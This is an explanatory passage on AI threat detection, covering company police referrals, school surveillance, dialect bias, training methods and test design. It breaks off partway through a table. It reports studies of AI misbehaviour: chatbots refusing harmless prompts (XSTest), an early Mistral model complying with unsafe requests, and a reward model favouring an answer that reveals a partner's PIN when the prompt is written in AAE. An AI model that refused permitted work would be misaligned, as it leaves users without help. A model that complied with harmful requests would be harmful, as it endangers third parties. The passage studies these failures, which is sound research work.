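In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) gave models the easier task of deciding whether a text contains a threat. They collected 915 threatening texts, 606 from a hate speech dataset and 309 from a corpus of threats. In one of their six tests, they mixed these with 5,000 non-hateful texts from the same hate speech dataset. They trained several programs on nine-tenths of the mixture and tested them on the rest. Three (Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) were small open language models, and the others used older methods. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

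| Program | Accuracy | Threats caught, out of 93 | Other texts flagged, out of 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (one version) | 84.6% | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted word counts | 88.9% | 42 | 15 |
| BERT | 89.4% | 46 | 16 |
| Gemma | 87.8% | 47 | 26 |
| Llama-2 | 94.6% | 70 | 9 |
| Mistral | 95.1% | 75 | 11 |

The Word2Vec program classified 85% of the texts correctly but caught only two of the 93 threats. A program whose vendor advertises only its accuracy could be nearly as useless. The two best language models did far better than the word counts, but even Mistral missed about a fifth of the threats.

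The programs may also have learned to recognise where a text came from. When Nguyen and colleagues took the 5,000 harmless texts from a different dataset, Llama-2 caught 79 threats and the word counts caught 55, each with four false alarms. The threats in that test differ from the other texts in source as well as in meaning, which could make them easier to detect without making them easier to understand. The labels are also imperfect. A threat such as "I'll kill my boss" is not hate speech, so some of the supposedly harmless texts could be threats.

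The study covers only what texts state and has no information about what their writers did. By its standard, the fish message would count as a threat, and the calm note about Daniel probably would not. A program with a perfect score could therefore get three of the four office messages wrong if someone used it to judge danger.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

Chatbot companies have to make this judgement about their own users. OpenAI first set out its practice in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post from August of that year, and gave more detail the following April in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The later post describes roughly these steps:

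1. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, search what users write and do for signs of trouble.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
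4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The company's wording became firmer between the two posts. In 2025 it said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, and in 2026 it said that it notifies them. It also said in the second post that its criteria are flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. A rule requiring all three would have excluded the calm note, which names Daniel and a time of day but no weapon.

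The word "imminent" still excludes some serious threats. Robert Bowers planned the synagogue attack for six months, and the man who attacked the Capital Gazette planned for two and a half years. A user in the first weeks of such a plan might be serious but not yet pose an imminent risk. OpenAI could ban that user, but it says most bans stay between the company and the user. In those cases the ban would show the user that somebody had noticed, without alerting the target, the user's family or the police.

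OpenAI also said in 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. This spares people the involuntary examinations that followed some school alerts in Polk County. But suicidal people are overrepresented among mass shooters who leak their intent, so reviewers cannot always treat self-harm and harm to others separately.

### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the number of conversations or users behind that figure, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the total for any earlier quarter. Staff might have reported one in ten of the flagged users they reviewed, or one in 10,000, and outsiders cannot tell which is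 closer. Nor can they tell how many of the people reported were dangerous, or how many dangerous people the reviewers dismissed. When violence is rare, most of the initial flags are almost certainly false.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI therefore seems to contact the police about possible violence far more often than governments contact it in an emergency, although the two figures cover different periods and kinds of contact.

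OpenAI said that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was conditionally released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June, before OpenAI made the 200 or so referrals it counted from July onwards.

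The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked evidence that could have helped or harmed him. The replies might show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that he kept asking despite repeated refusals. In Paul Chambers's airport case, too, one side of an exchange looked much worse than the whole exchange might have.

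OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not promised to include referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful additions would be what the police found about referred users and the results of a second review of a random sample of dismissed cases. These would still leave out anyone the automated systems never flagged.

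### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in 2025 without telling the police. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), the company's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence, but OpenAI decided they did not meet its threshold for referral.

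Other claims are in dispute. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting and that OpenAI executives tried to hide and play down its role. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company could have prevented the attack. Staff did flag the account, but that doesn't prove these allegations.

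Whether OpenAI's decision not to call the police was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many other users had similar conversations and hurt nobody, a number the company has not published. It also depends on what she wrote, since "conversations about gun violence" could describe a history essay or a list of classmates to shoot.

The threshold itself deserves more criticism. If it required an imminent threat, as OpenAI's August 2025 post described, someone who would attack months later could fall below it however serious she was. Threat assessors instead ask whether a person is moving towards an attack or away from one. OpenAI's staff had little chance of judging that, because once they banned a user they could no longer see what she wrote unless she came back under another account. Local police could have asked people who knew her and checked their own records. Nobody can know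 whether they would have done so, or whether it would have stopped her.

### The diary

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, did report a user in Florida to law enforcement in September 2026, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). According to the arrest report, the woman wrote on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators say that Anthropic's system, which looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, passed the messages to human reviewers, who contacted law enforcement.

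Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident, and by September 30 she faced a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff says she later described using AI like a diary. It is established that Anthropic reported her and that she faces a charge, but the account of what she wrote is an allegation until a court accepts it. The charge also doesn't show whether she meant it.

The fact that someone wrote in a diary is weak evidence of whether a threat is genuine, although headlines about a diary make this sound like a false alarm. Most of the people in the Secret Service study of attacks on public figures had confided in a diary or in someone close to them. Someone who writes in private has no audience to frighten or amuse, which removes one innocent explanation for violent words. But many people vent in diaries because nobody will read them, and most of them never hurt anyone.

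The second message matters more than the violent phrase. Buying a gun is legal and common in Florida, but any threat assessor would want to check quickly if someone named a target and a day later said she had bought a gun. An officer can find out whether the gun exists and when she bought it. The two messages together would warrant the same check even if neither contained a hostile word.

According to TechSpot, the Florida statute covers a written threat only if the writer made it in a way that lets another person view it. A court may therefore have to decide whether typing to a chatbot qualifies, given that Anthropic's staff could and did read her messages. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would show whether she was going to attack. If she never hurts anyone, that could be because she never intended to or because the deputies came in time.

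Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October, so its reasons are known only through investigators. Its privacy policy lets it give police personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. On paper, this is looser than OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk to others. These two cases don't show that the looser standard works better. One became famous because of a massacre and the other because of an arrest, and neither is evidence of how often either company's reviewers are right.

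### Jokes on school accounts

Schools monitor accounts that children use both for homework and for joking with friends. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, which monitored the school's accounts, detected the comment, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her family says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she spent the night in a cell, unable to speak to her parents. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

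The joke was offensive, and a school could reasonably have told her so. But the teasing and the question came just before it in the same chat, and gave anyone who read them good reason to treat the comment as transient. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the incident as a teachable moment. This is partly fair, because the software did not decide to arrest her. A 2023 Tennessee law also required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a rule leaves little time for questions and makes a sensitive alarm much more harmful.

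Similar arrests have followed elsewhere. Snapchat's report to the FBI, mentioned earlier, was about a joke a Florida girl made about school shootings in a private story, and police arrested her at school within hours. *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'* (Frigerio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 police in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old who had allegedly typed that phrase and "im just kidding" on a school laptop. Although "im just kidding" doesn't prove that she was joking, "how to kill the president" is not a threat, since it doesn't say that anyone will do anything. It could be the start of a search about Lincoln's assassination.

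False alarms also come from messages that contain no hostility. In Lawrence, Kansas, about a quarter of the alerts that officials dismissed, over 200, came from homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as possible nudity, and students had to show officials their own copies to prove otherwise. These figures are based on officials' decisions about each alert, not on what the students did later. They also exclude any messages the software missed, because those triggered no alert.

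Companies usually keep their alert figures private. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech and has supported a lawsuit over school surveillance, cites the Associated Press as reporting that no independent research has confirmed the industry's claims of saving thousands of lives. The software may still help, and Lawrence officials credit it with finding dozens of imminent threats. A district could well decide that finding them is worth several hundred false alarms if the usual response to an alert is a quiet conversation, but that many false alarms would be much harder to defend if the usual response were an arrest.

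### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour or reliability.

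The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. If a company in France bought a program that read employees' emails and predicted from their writing style who would assault a colleague, the ban would appear to cover it, because assault is a crime and the program would judge people by their characteristics. A detective who already had evidence that someone had followed Daniel home could still use a program to search that person's messages for more evidence.

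Much of the software that screens people's writing falls outside the ban because it doesn't predict crime. Examples include toxicity classifiers and programs that look for signs of suicide risk. The word "solely" also narrows the ban, since a developer could argue that a program relies on more than profiling if it also uses a specific statement, such as a threat. The law therefore prohibits predicting crime from style alone, but it doesn't ensure that a program that uses both style and evidence weighs them sensibly.

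### What reviewers can find out

Company reviewers can see context that a single message lacks. They can see that a violent passage belongs to the ninth chapter of a novel, or that a user has written about the same neighbour every night for a month. They may also notice that someone has opened a new account after a ban. But the user typed everything the reviewers see, and may have lied, exaggerated or left out something important.

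When the user is the author, as in the Florida case, a chatbot can ask questions, as a school team does. If someone writes that they will shoot up a sheriff's office, calmly asking what happened that day might reveal an eviction, a brother's death or a plan. The person can lie, but a reviewer would learn far more from an honest answer than from the original sentence, and a person who is only venting may welcome the question.

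People who know the author can check facts that aren't in the transcript. A sister may know that he always talks like this, or that he has stopped eating and given away his guitar. A teacher may have seen two boys make up after a fight. The police can find out whether someone has bought a gun, has a history of violence or is under a protection order, though a visit from an officer is more frightening than a question from a friend.

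Someone investigating the calm note about Daniel would need only a few such facts. They could ask Daniel whether there had been a quarrel, check whether the author's desk overlooks the side door, and ask the author why the dog needed a new home.

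## Training a model to set style aside

If swearing or dialect helps a model give the expected answers during training, the model will learn to base its answers on them. Developers can make this less likely by changing the labels on the training examples, the errors that training penalises, the instructions that accompany each message, or the way they grade the model's answers. They can also change how the model handles dialect internally, or translate a message before giving it to the model.

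### Who should write the labels

A threat-assessment model needs training labels that record whether a message contains evidence that someone may be preparing to hurt somebody. Toxicity labels are little use for this because they record how rude a text seems. Ideally the labels would record what the author did next, but hardly anyone has that information, so developers have to rely on readers to judge the messages.

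Toxicity labels can vary with the beliefs of the people who assign them. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English (AAE) toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Training data contains little other AAE that could correct such labels. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text.

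People who speak a writer's dialect and know the neighbourhood can tell what is ordinary and what a message refers to. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes a Columbia University project on tweets by young people in Chicago who had links to gangs. The university hired two young men formerly in gangs to interpret the tweets. One tweet seemed to deny killing somebody, but they recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. They also found references to violence that an outsider would have missed. A clapping-hands emoji could refer to shooting someone, and a user who wrote about smoking "Jay" was mocking a rival the user had allegedly killed.

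Social work students then labelled tweets by a method that would suit threat assessment too:

1. Write down what the post seems to mean without any context, to expose your own assumptions.
2. Look up unfamiliar words, emoji and hashtags.
3. Study the author, the author's friends, the replies and any offline events that the post mentions.
4. Compare the new interpretation with the first one, and record the evidence for it.

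Two students labelled each tweet, and one of the young men or a researcher settled disagreements. The experts' explanations also helped the team build a program that identifies parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. It was right 89.8% of the time on these tweets, compared with 81.5% for an existing program designed for Twitter. This shows that local knowledge helps software process the language, but not that it helps software recognise danger.

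### Community experts saw more aggression

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), a later comparison from the same project, found that people from the community called more tweets aggressive than social work students did, though one might expect them to call fewer aggressive. Two Black Chicagoans who knew the local gangs and two social work students each labelled 1,851 tweets with images. The Chicagoans marked 13.4% and 20.3% of them as aggressive, and the students marked 2.9% and 4.8%.

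Much of the difference involved hand signs in the pictures. The experts knew which signs showed loyalty to a gang and which insulted one, but the signs had no detectable effect on the students' labels. More students would therefore probably not have solved the problem. Patton and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. The students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype, and the experts may have worried more about missing a threat because people they knew could die.

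The researchers also deliberately did not tell the experts what counted as aggression, so the two groups may have used different definitions. Nobody recorded which users became violent, so the study cannot show whose labels were better. But a developer who hires community experts only to reduce false positives may not get that result.

A developer can also lose the experts' knowledge when combining votes. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) reports that at least one rater called 457 of these tweets aggressive, but a majority agreed on only 185. Each tweet had two student votes and two expert votes, plus a fifth if the students disagreed. When both experts saw aggression and neither student did, the vote was tied and the tweet had no majority for aggression.

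Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are right either, because they can all miss the same thing. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), which used other tweets from the same network, agreement about aggression was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, before young people from Chicago settled the remaining disputes.

These labels are unsuitable for training a model to judge danger because the project's definition of aggression includes insults as well as threats and plans for retaliation. The fish message would count as aggression under that definition. It would be better to ask someone from the community what a message means, and then ask a threat assessor whether that meaning is evidence of danger.

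### Labels written by a model

Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow, so some developers have a language model do it. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven collections of text, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English (AAE) into categories such as hate, abuse and offensive language more often than tweets in Standard American English (SAE), and had a higher false-positive rate for AAE.

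When Okpala and Cheng then mentioned the dialect in the prompts, AAE tweets were classified as hateful or offensive more often. In Sap's test, the same kind of information had made human raters more lenient. People may take a note about dialect as a reminder to make allowances, whereas a model may associate the dialect's name with hostile text from its training data. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that an instruction that helps human raters will help a model.

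This kind of bias is easy to miss. Suppose a labelling model calls 65 of 100 AAE messages angry, but only 50 of their SAE counterparts. A classifier that learns to reproduce those labels perfectly will have the same gap. If the developer also uses the labelling model to label the final test data, the classifier will score 100%.

### A training loss for pairs

Matched and contrast pairs can build the distinction between style and evidence directly into training. Suppose a model gives each message *x* a danger score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which could have three parts:

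loss = task error + A × matched-pair penalty + B × contrast-pair penalty

- **Task error** is the average of (*f(x)* − *y*)². The label *y* is 1 if the message contains evidence of danger and 0 if it does not.
- **The matched-pair penalty** is the average of (*f(a)* − *f(b)*)², where *a* and *b* have the same content in different styles.
- **The contrast-pair penalty** is the average of max(0, *m* − (*f(d)* − *f(h)*)), where *d* contains evidence of danger and *h* is its harmless partner. It falls to zero once *d* scores higher than *h* by at least the margin *m*.

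The developer chooses the margin and the weights A and B. The table applies this loss to four imaginary models, with a margin of 0.5. The calm and angry notes are the matched pair. The angry note and the fish message form one contrast pair, and the calm note and the polite request form the other.

| What the model scores | Calm note | Angry note | Fish message | Polite request | Task error | Matched-pair penalty | Contrast-pair penalty |
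|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Nothing: everyone gets 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Evidence, with 0.3 added for swearing | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Evidence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives everyone the same score has a matched-pair penalty of zero, because *f(a)* − *f(b)* is zero for every pair. A developer who used only this penalty could end up with a model that treats all styles equally but can't distinguish genuine threats.

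Task error should discourage a model from giving everyone the same score, but it hardly does so when danger is rare. If one training example in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.001 has a task error of about 0.001, which looks almost perfect. Its contrast-pair penalty is still 0.5, because no dangerous message scores higher than its harmless partner. However, the contrast-pair penalty is zero for the model that adds 0.3 for swearing, so only the other two parts of the loss penalize that model.

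### Writing good pairs

The two halves of a matched pair have to contain the same evidence. If someone translates "He be at the side door at six" as "He's at the side door at six", the translation no longer shows that the writer knows his routine. Penalising the model for scoring that pair differently would teach it to ignore a warning sign.

Rules can convert SAE into AAE with little effort, but the result may not read like something a person wrote. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used one set of rules that imitates pronunciation in spelling. Linguistics students who spoke AAE had rated its output at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Speakers of the dialect should therefore write the pairs, or at least correct them.

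A developer also needs contrast pairs in each dialect. If every AAE example in the training data is harmless, the model may learn to treat AAE as a sign of safety and miss an AAE version of the calm note. What a model learns in one dialect may not carry over well to another. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how nine models' internal settings would change after learning from a single text. The SAE and AAE versions of the same reasoning problem produced less similar changes than two unrelated problems in SAE did.

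The matched-pair penalty also makes the model discard any useful information that style contains. For dialect, fairness justifies the loss. Whether the model should ignore abuse is harder to decide, because abuse was associated with a higher risk of approach among the aggrieved people in the study of threats to public figures. A developer could use a smaller penalty for pairs that differ in abuse, but choosing its size would require much better data than a sample of 51 aggrieved people.

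### Asking for evidence before a verdict

A developer can also change the instructions. A written policy might tell the model that swearing, insults, spelling and dialect are not evidence, and make it answer five questions before it gives a verdict:

- **Target:** Who might get hurt?
- **Plan:** Does the message give a time, a place or a method?
- **Means:** Could the author carry it out, for instance with a weapon they own?
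- **Preparation:** What has the author already done, such as following someone or making a will?
- **Context:** Who was meant to read the message, what came before it, and could it be a joke, a lyric or a quotation?

For each question, the model has to quote the relevant words or write "not stated". This wording avoids a problem in Acklin's trial, where the model marked unclear items as absent. The model then chooses between "no sign of danger", "someone should look into this" and "too little to judge", and explains what could change its answer. A good response to the fish message would be:

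> Read literally, the message threatens to kill "whoever microwaved fish", an unnamed colleague. It gives no time, place, method or means, and mentions no preparation. In an office chat, the author is complaining about a smell, and people often exaggerate like this about small annoyances. Earlier messages are not available. The message is rude, but nothing in it suggests that the author means to hurt anyone. If the language bothers people, someone could ask the author to tone it down. The assessment could change if the author has a continuing quarrel with one colleague or has been following somebody.

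For the calm note, the model would name Daniel as the target and quote the time and the side door under "plan". It would list three weeks of watching, the will and the dog under "preparation". It would find nothing about means, but would still recommend that someone look into the note promptly.

"Too little to judge" is the right verdict on a message such as "Don't come to work on Friday", if that is all the model has. The author could be warning a friend about an attack or telling them about a burst pipe. The model should then ask who sent the message and whether there is an ordinary reason to stay at home. Developers also need to penalise this verdict when the model has enough to judge, because a model that always gives it is no help in telling threats from harmless messages.

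The instructions may not fully override what the model learned earlier. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, a Caltech paper, reports tests of nine models on five collections of text related to toxicity, and warns that a model's own idea of toxicity may differ from the written definition and lean towards the majority's view. Putting the questions first doesn't solve this, since a model could react to the tone and then choose evidence to match. Developers could discourage that by comparing the model's answers to the five questions, as well as its verdicts, for the calm note and the angry note. Both notes should produce the same target, plan and preparation.

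### What a model specification says about intent

Some companies publish specifications that describe how their chatbots should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi lists the default behaviours in the first version of OpenAI's specification, from 2024. They include "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and asking clarifying questions when necessary. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* recommends consulting the preamble when it is unclear how to apply the specification.

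The default of assuming good intentions applies to the person using the chatbot. If a worried colleague pastes in the calm note, the model should assume that the colleague means well, but the default doesn't cover the note's author. In the Florida diary case, the user and the author were the same person. Assuming good intentions is a sensible starting point there too, but the model would be wrong to keep assuming them after the user has named a target and bought a gun. At that point, the default of asking clarifying questions would be more useful.

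### The program that grades the answers

Developers often train chatbots further with a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so a biased reward model could undo earlier training.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, then converted the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) and tested the models again. Every model chose the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In Standard American English, a reward model correctly scored the refusal higher, but in AAE it scored the answer that gave a PIN higher.

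The evidence that reward models penalise AAE is mixed. All 17 models gave higher scores to SAE answers than to machine-converted AAE ones. But on 2,365 texts that people had written in AAE, each with a human translation into SAE, only six models scored the SAE versions significantly higher. Nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The converter's unnatural English may have lowered the scores more than the dialect did. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they came without prompts and reward models normally score replies to prompts. Yang also found that reward models scored words found only in AAE above words found only in SAE when the words appeared alone, but often penalised AAE in full passages, depending on the model and the task.

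For threat assessment, whether the reward model still ranks the answers correctly matters more than whether it prefers one dialect. The table shows invented scores for two assessments of a harmless complaint, written in SAE and in AAE.

| Message and reward model | Score for "no sign of danger" | Score for "may be dangerous" | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, either reward model | 2.0 | 1.0 | No sign of danger |
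| AAE, first reward model | 1.5 | 0.5 | No sign of danger |
| AAE, second reward model | 1.5 | 1.8 | May be dangerous |

The first reward model lowers both scores by the same amount when the message is in African American English (AAE), so the chatbot still learns the right answer. The second would teach it to suspect AAE speakers. A developer should therefore check that the difference between the two scores stays about the same when only the dialect of the message changes.

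### Hiding the dialect or teaching it

Two methods take opposite approaches to changing what a classifier learns about dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to hide dialect through adversarial training. In this kind of training, a second program learns to detect African American English (AAE) from the classifier's internal representation of a text, and the classifier learns to make that difficult while still detecting hate speech. This substantially reduced false positives for AAE and hardly affected overall performance.

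Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, instead trained a model to recognise AAE while it learned to answer five questions about online posts, such as whether a post was offensive and whether the offence was deliberate. The dialect task was meant to help the model tell features of AAE from signs of offence. The model did better than the best earlier system on four of the five questions, and the dialect task made its performance more equal across dialects. However, the method needs dialect labels, and the program that supplied them was wrong about a fifth of the time in a balanced test.

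For threat assessment, teaching the dialect seems the better approach. A model that can't detect AAE may also miss that "he be at the side door" describes a routine. But a model that recognises a dialect could also learn to treat its speakers worse, so the side task can't replace the matched-pair penalty. The side task may also help recent models less, since Yang could tell from nine models' internal states, with at least 99% accuracy, whether a problem was in AAE or SAE, although nobody had trained those models to label the dialect.

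### Steering a model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it represents each piece as long lists of numbers called activations. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on six open models, which all tended to continue AAE text in SAE. The researchers compared the activations for 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts and averaged the differences to get a direction, *v*. They then added some of that direction at four layers of the model:

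new activations = old activations + strength × *v*

This made the models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, from a set that included prompting and further training. The models kept most of their fluency in SAE.

A model that writes African American English more readily may still rate people who use it unfavorably. The developer of a threat-assessment model might instead try to remove the part of the activations that runs along *v*, but that could also remove the meaning of habitual "be". Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

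A single direction may also be too crude for judging messages. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, studied a small model that labelled toxic comments better after they optimised its prompt. They tried to reproduce the improvement by adding the average change in activations, but this worked no better than adding a random direction of the same size. Transferring each comment's own change reproduced most of the effect. This suggests that the right adjustment can differ from message to message, though the study wasn't about dialect.

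### Rewriting into standard English first

Translating messages into Standard American English before the model judges them seems like the simplest method, because a model can't react to African American English that isn't in its input. Translation has had some success in correcting labels. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes how Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to convert tweets from a Black-aligned dialect to a white-aligned one and correct their toxicity labels. A model trained on the corrected labels had a lower false-positive rate for the Black-aligned tweets.

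When a translation replaces the original message, any translation error becomes part of the text being judged. In the Chicago tweets, "clapped" meant shot, so a translator that took it to mean applauded would turn a warning into a compliment. The steering researchers object that this method erases the dialect instead of correcting the bias against it. Anyone who wants to check the verdict also has to work from the translation instead of the author's own words.

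A safer design would judge both versions and send any disagreement to a person who knows the dialect. That person might have many cases to review. In the steering study, six models classified texts as positive, negative or neutral, and they gave the AAE and SAE versions different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

### No test on dangerousness

No published study seems to have tested any of these methods on judging whether a writer is dangerous. Researchers tested three of them (hiding the dialect, teaching it and correcting labels) on judgements of toxicity, hate speech or similar qualities, and tested steering on dialect preference. The reward-model studies used general questions and reasoning problems. The Chicago project came closest in subject because it aimed to prevent gang violence, but its programs learned to recognise aggression, grief and drug use in posts.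 The three-part loss and the five questions are reasonable designs, but no direct evidence supports them. The closest test of the five questions is Acklin's trial with a checklist, which covered a single case.

Training may also change a model's answers more than the associations behind them. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, gave models ten everyday conflicts and asked how people of various races, ages and places would respond. When the models chose from a list, they always picked the most passive response. The researchers then measured the probability five models assigned to prewritten peaceful, non-violent and violent responses, and one model ranked the violent ones highest 77% of the time. The wording of the responses may explain some of this, and answering in character differs from assessing someone else. Even so, Myers and Gao advise violence-prevention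 programmes not to use language models to detect violence yet.

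## Testing a model for the distinction

A school considering buying a threat-assessment tool can test whether it distinguishes abrasive style from danger, even if the school doesn't know how the tool works. The test needs messages in which style and evidence of danger vary independently. If every serious message contained swearing and every harmless one was polite, a model that detected only swear words would score perfectly.

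### A grid of styles and evidence

The table shows one scenario, a quarrel over a parking space, in five styles. The harmless message is the first sentence alone. The ambiguous message adds the text in the next column, and the serious message also adds the text in the last column.

| Style | Harmless | Ambiguous: add | Serious: also add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Daniel keeps parking in my space." | "I'll be waiting by his car tonight." | "He always walks there alone. I bought a gun this morning." |
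| Profane | "Fucking Daniel keeps parking in my space." | "I'll be waiting by his fucking car tonight." | "He always walks there alone. I bought a fucking gun this morning." |
| Blunt | "Daniel keeps taking my space. Unacceptable." | "I'll be at his car tonight." | "He always walks there alone. Bought a gun this morning." |
| AAE | "Daniel be parking in my space." | "I'ma be waiting by his car tonight." | "He be walking there by hisself. I bought a gun this morning." |
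| Satirical | "Congratulations to Daniel, winner of the award for parking in my space." | "I'll be waiting by his car tonight to present it." | "He always walks there alone. I bought a gun this morning." |

Any two messages in the same column form a matched pair, and the harmless and serious messages in each row form a contrast pair. Waiting by somebody's car could lead to a conversation or an ambush, so the ambiguous message has no correct label. A sensible model might ask for more information or suggest that someone look into it, but it should respond the same way to all five styles.

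Satire fits the grid least well, because a reader may wonder whether the gun is part of the joke. The tester could add a fact from outside the joke, such as a receipt for the gun, to make the evidence as strong as in the other styles.

A full test needs many scenarios that a model can't pass with simple tricks. A model could pass this one by looking for the word "gun", so some harmless messages should contain alarming words ("I bought a glue gun this morning") and some serious ones should mention no weapon. Harmless messages also need some everyday detail, or a model could pick out the serious ones by their length.

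### Earlier tests of this kind

The hate-speech test *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 sentences in 29 groups, each testing one ability. The researchers chose the groups after interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and they made each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible. Their results show why a test needs both hateful and harmless sentences. Perspective, a commercial product, caught every direct threat against a protected group but wrongly flagged 96% of sentences like "No immigrant deserves to die." SiftNinja, another commercial product, correctly allowed 96% of those sentences but caught fewer than 5% of the direct threats.

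*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, such as one about killing a person. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. An early Mistral model fully refused only two, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

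Both tests have successors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds multi-turn conversations.

Conversations matter for threat assessment because it depends heavily on context, which HateCheck excludes. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle high-risk mental health conversations, is a useful template for a larger grid. Its 200 cases vary 122 features, such as a person's history and how they disclose a problem, and some involve no risk. Each conversation can last 20 turns.

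### Five measures on a small table

Suppose a model estimates the percentage chance that each message contains serious evidence of danger, and flags any message that scores 50 or more. The table shows invented scores for seven messages, each written in all five styles.

| Style | Four harmless messages | One ambiguous message | Two serious messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 40 | 70, 90 |
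| Blunt | 5, 10, 20, 30 | 40 | 70, 90 |
| Profane | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 70 | 80, 95 |
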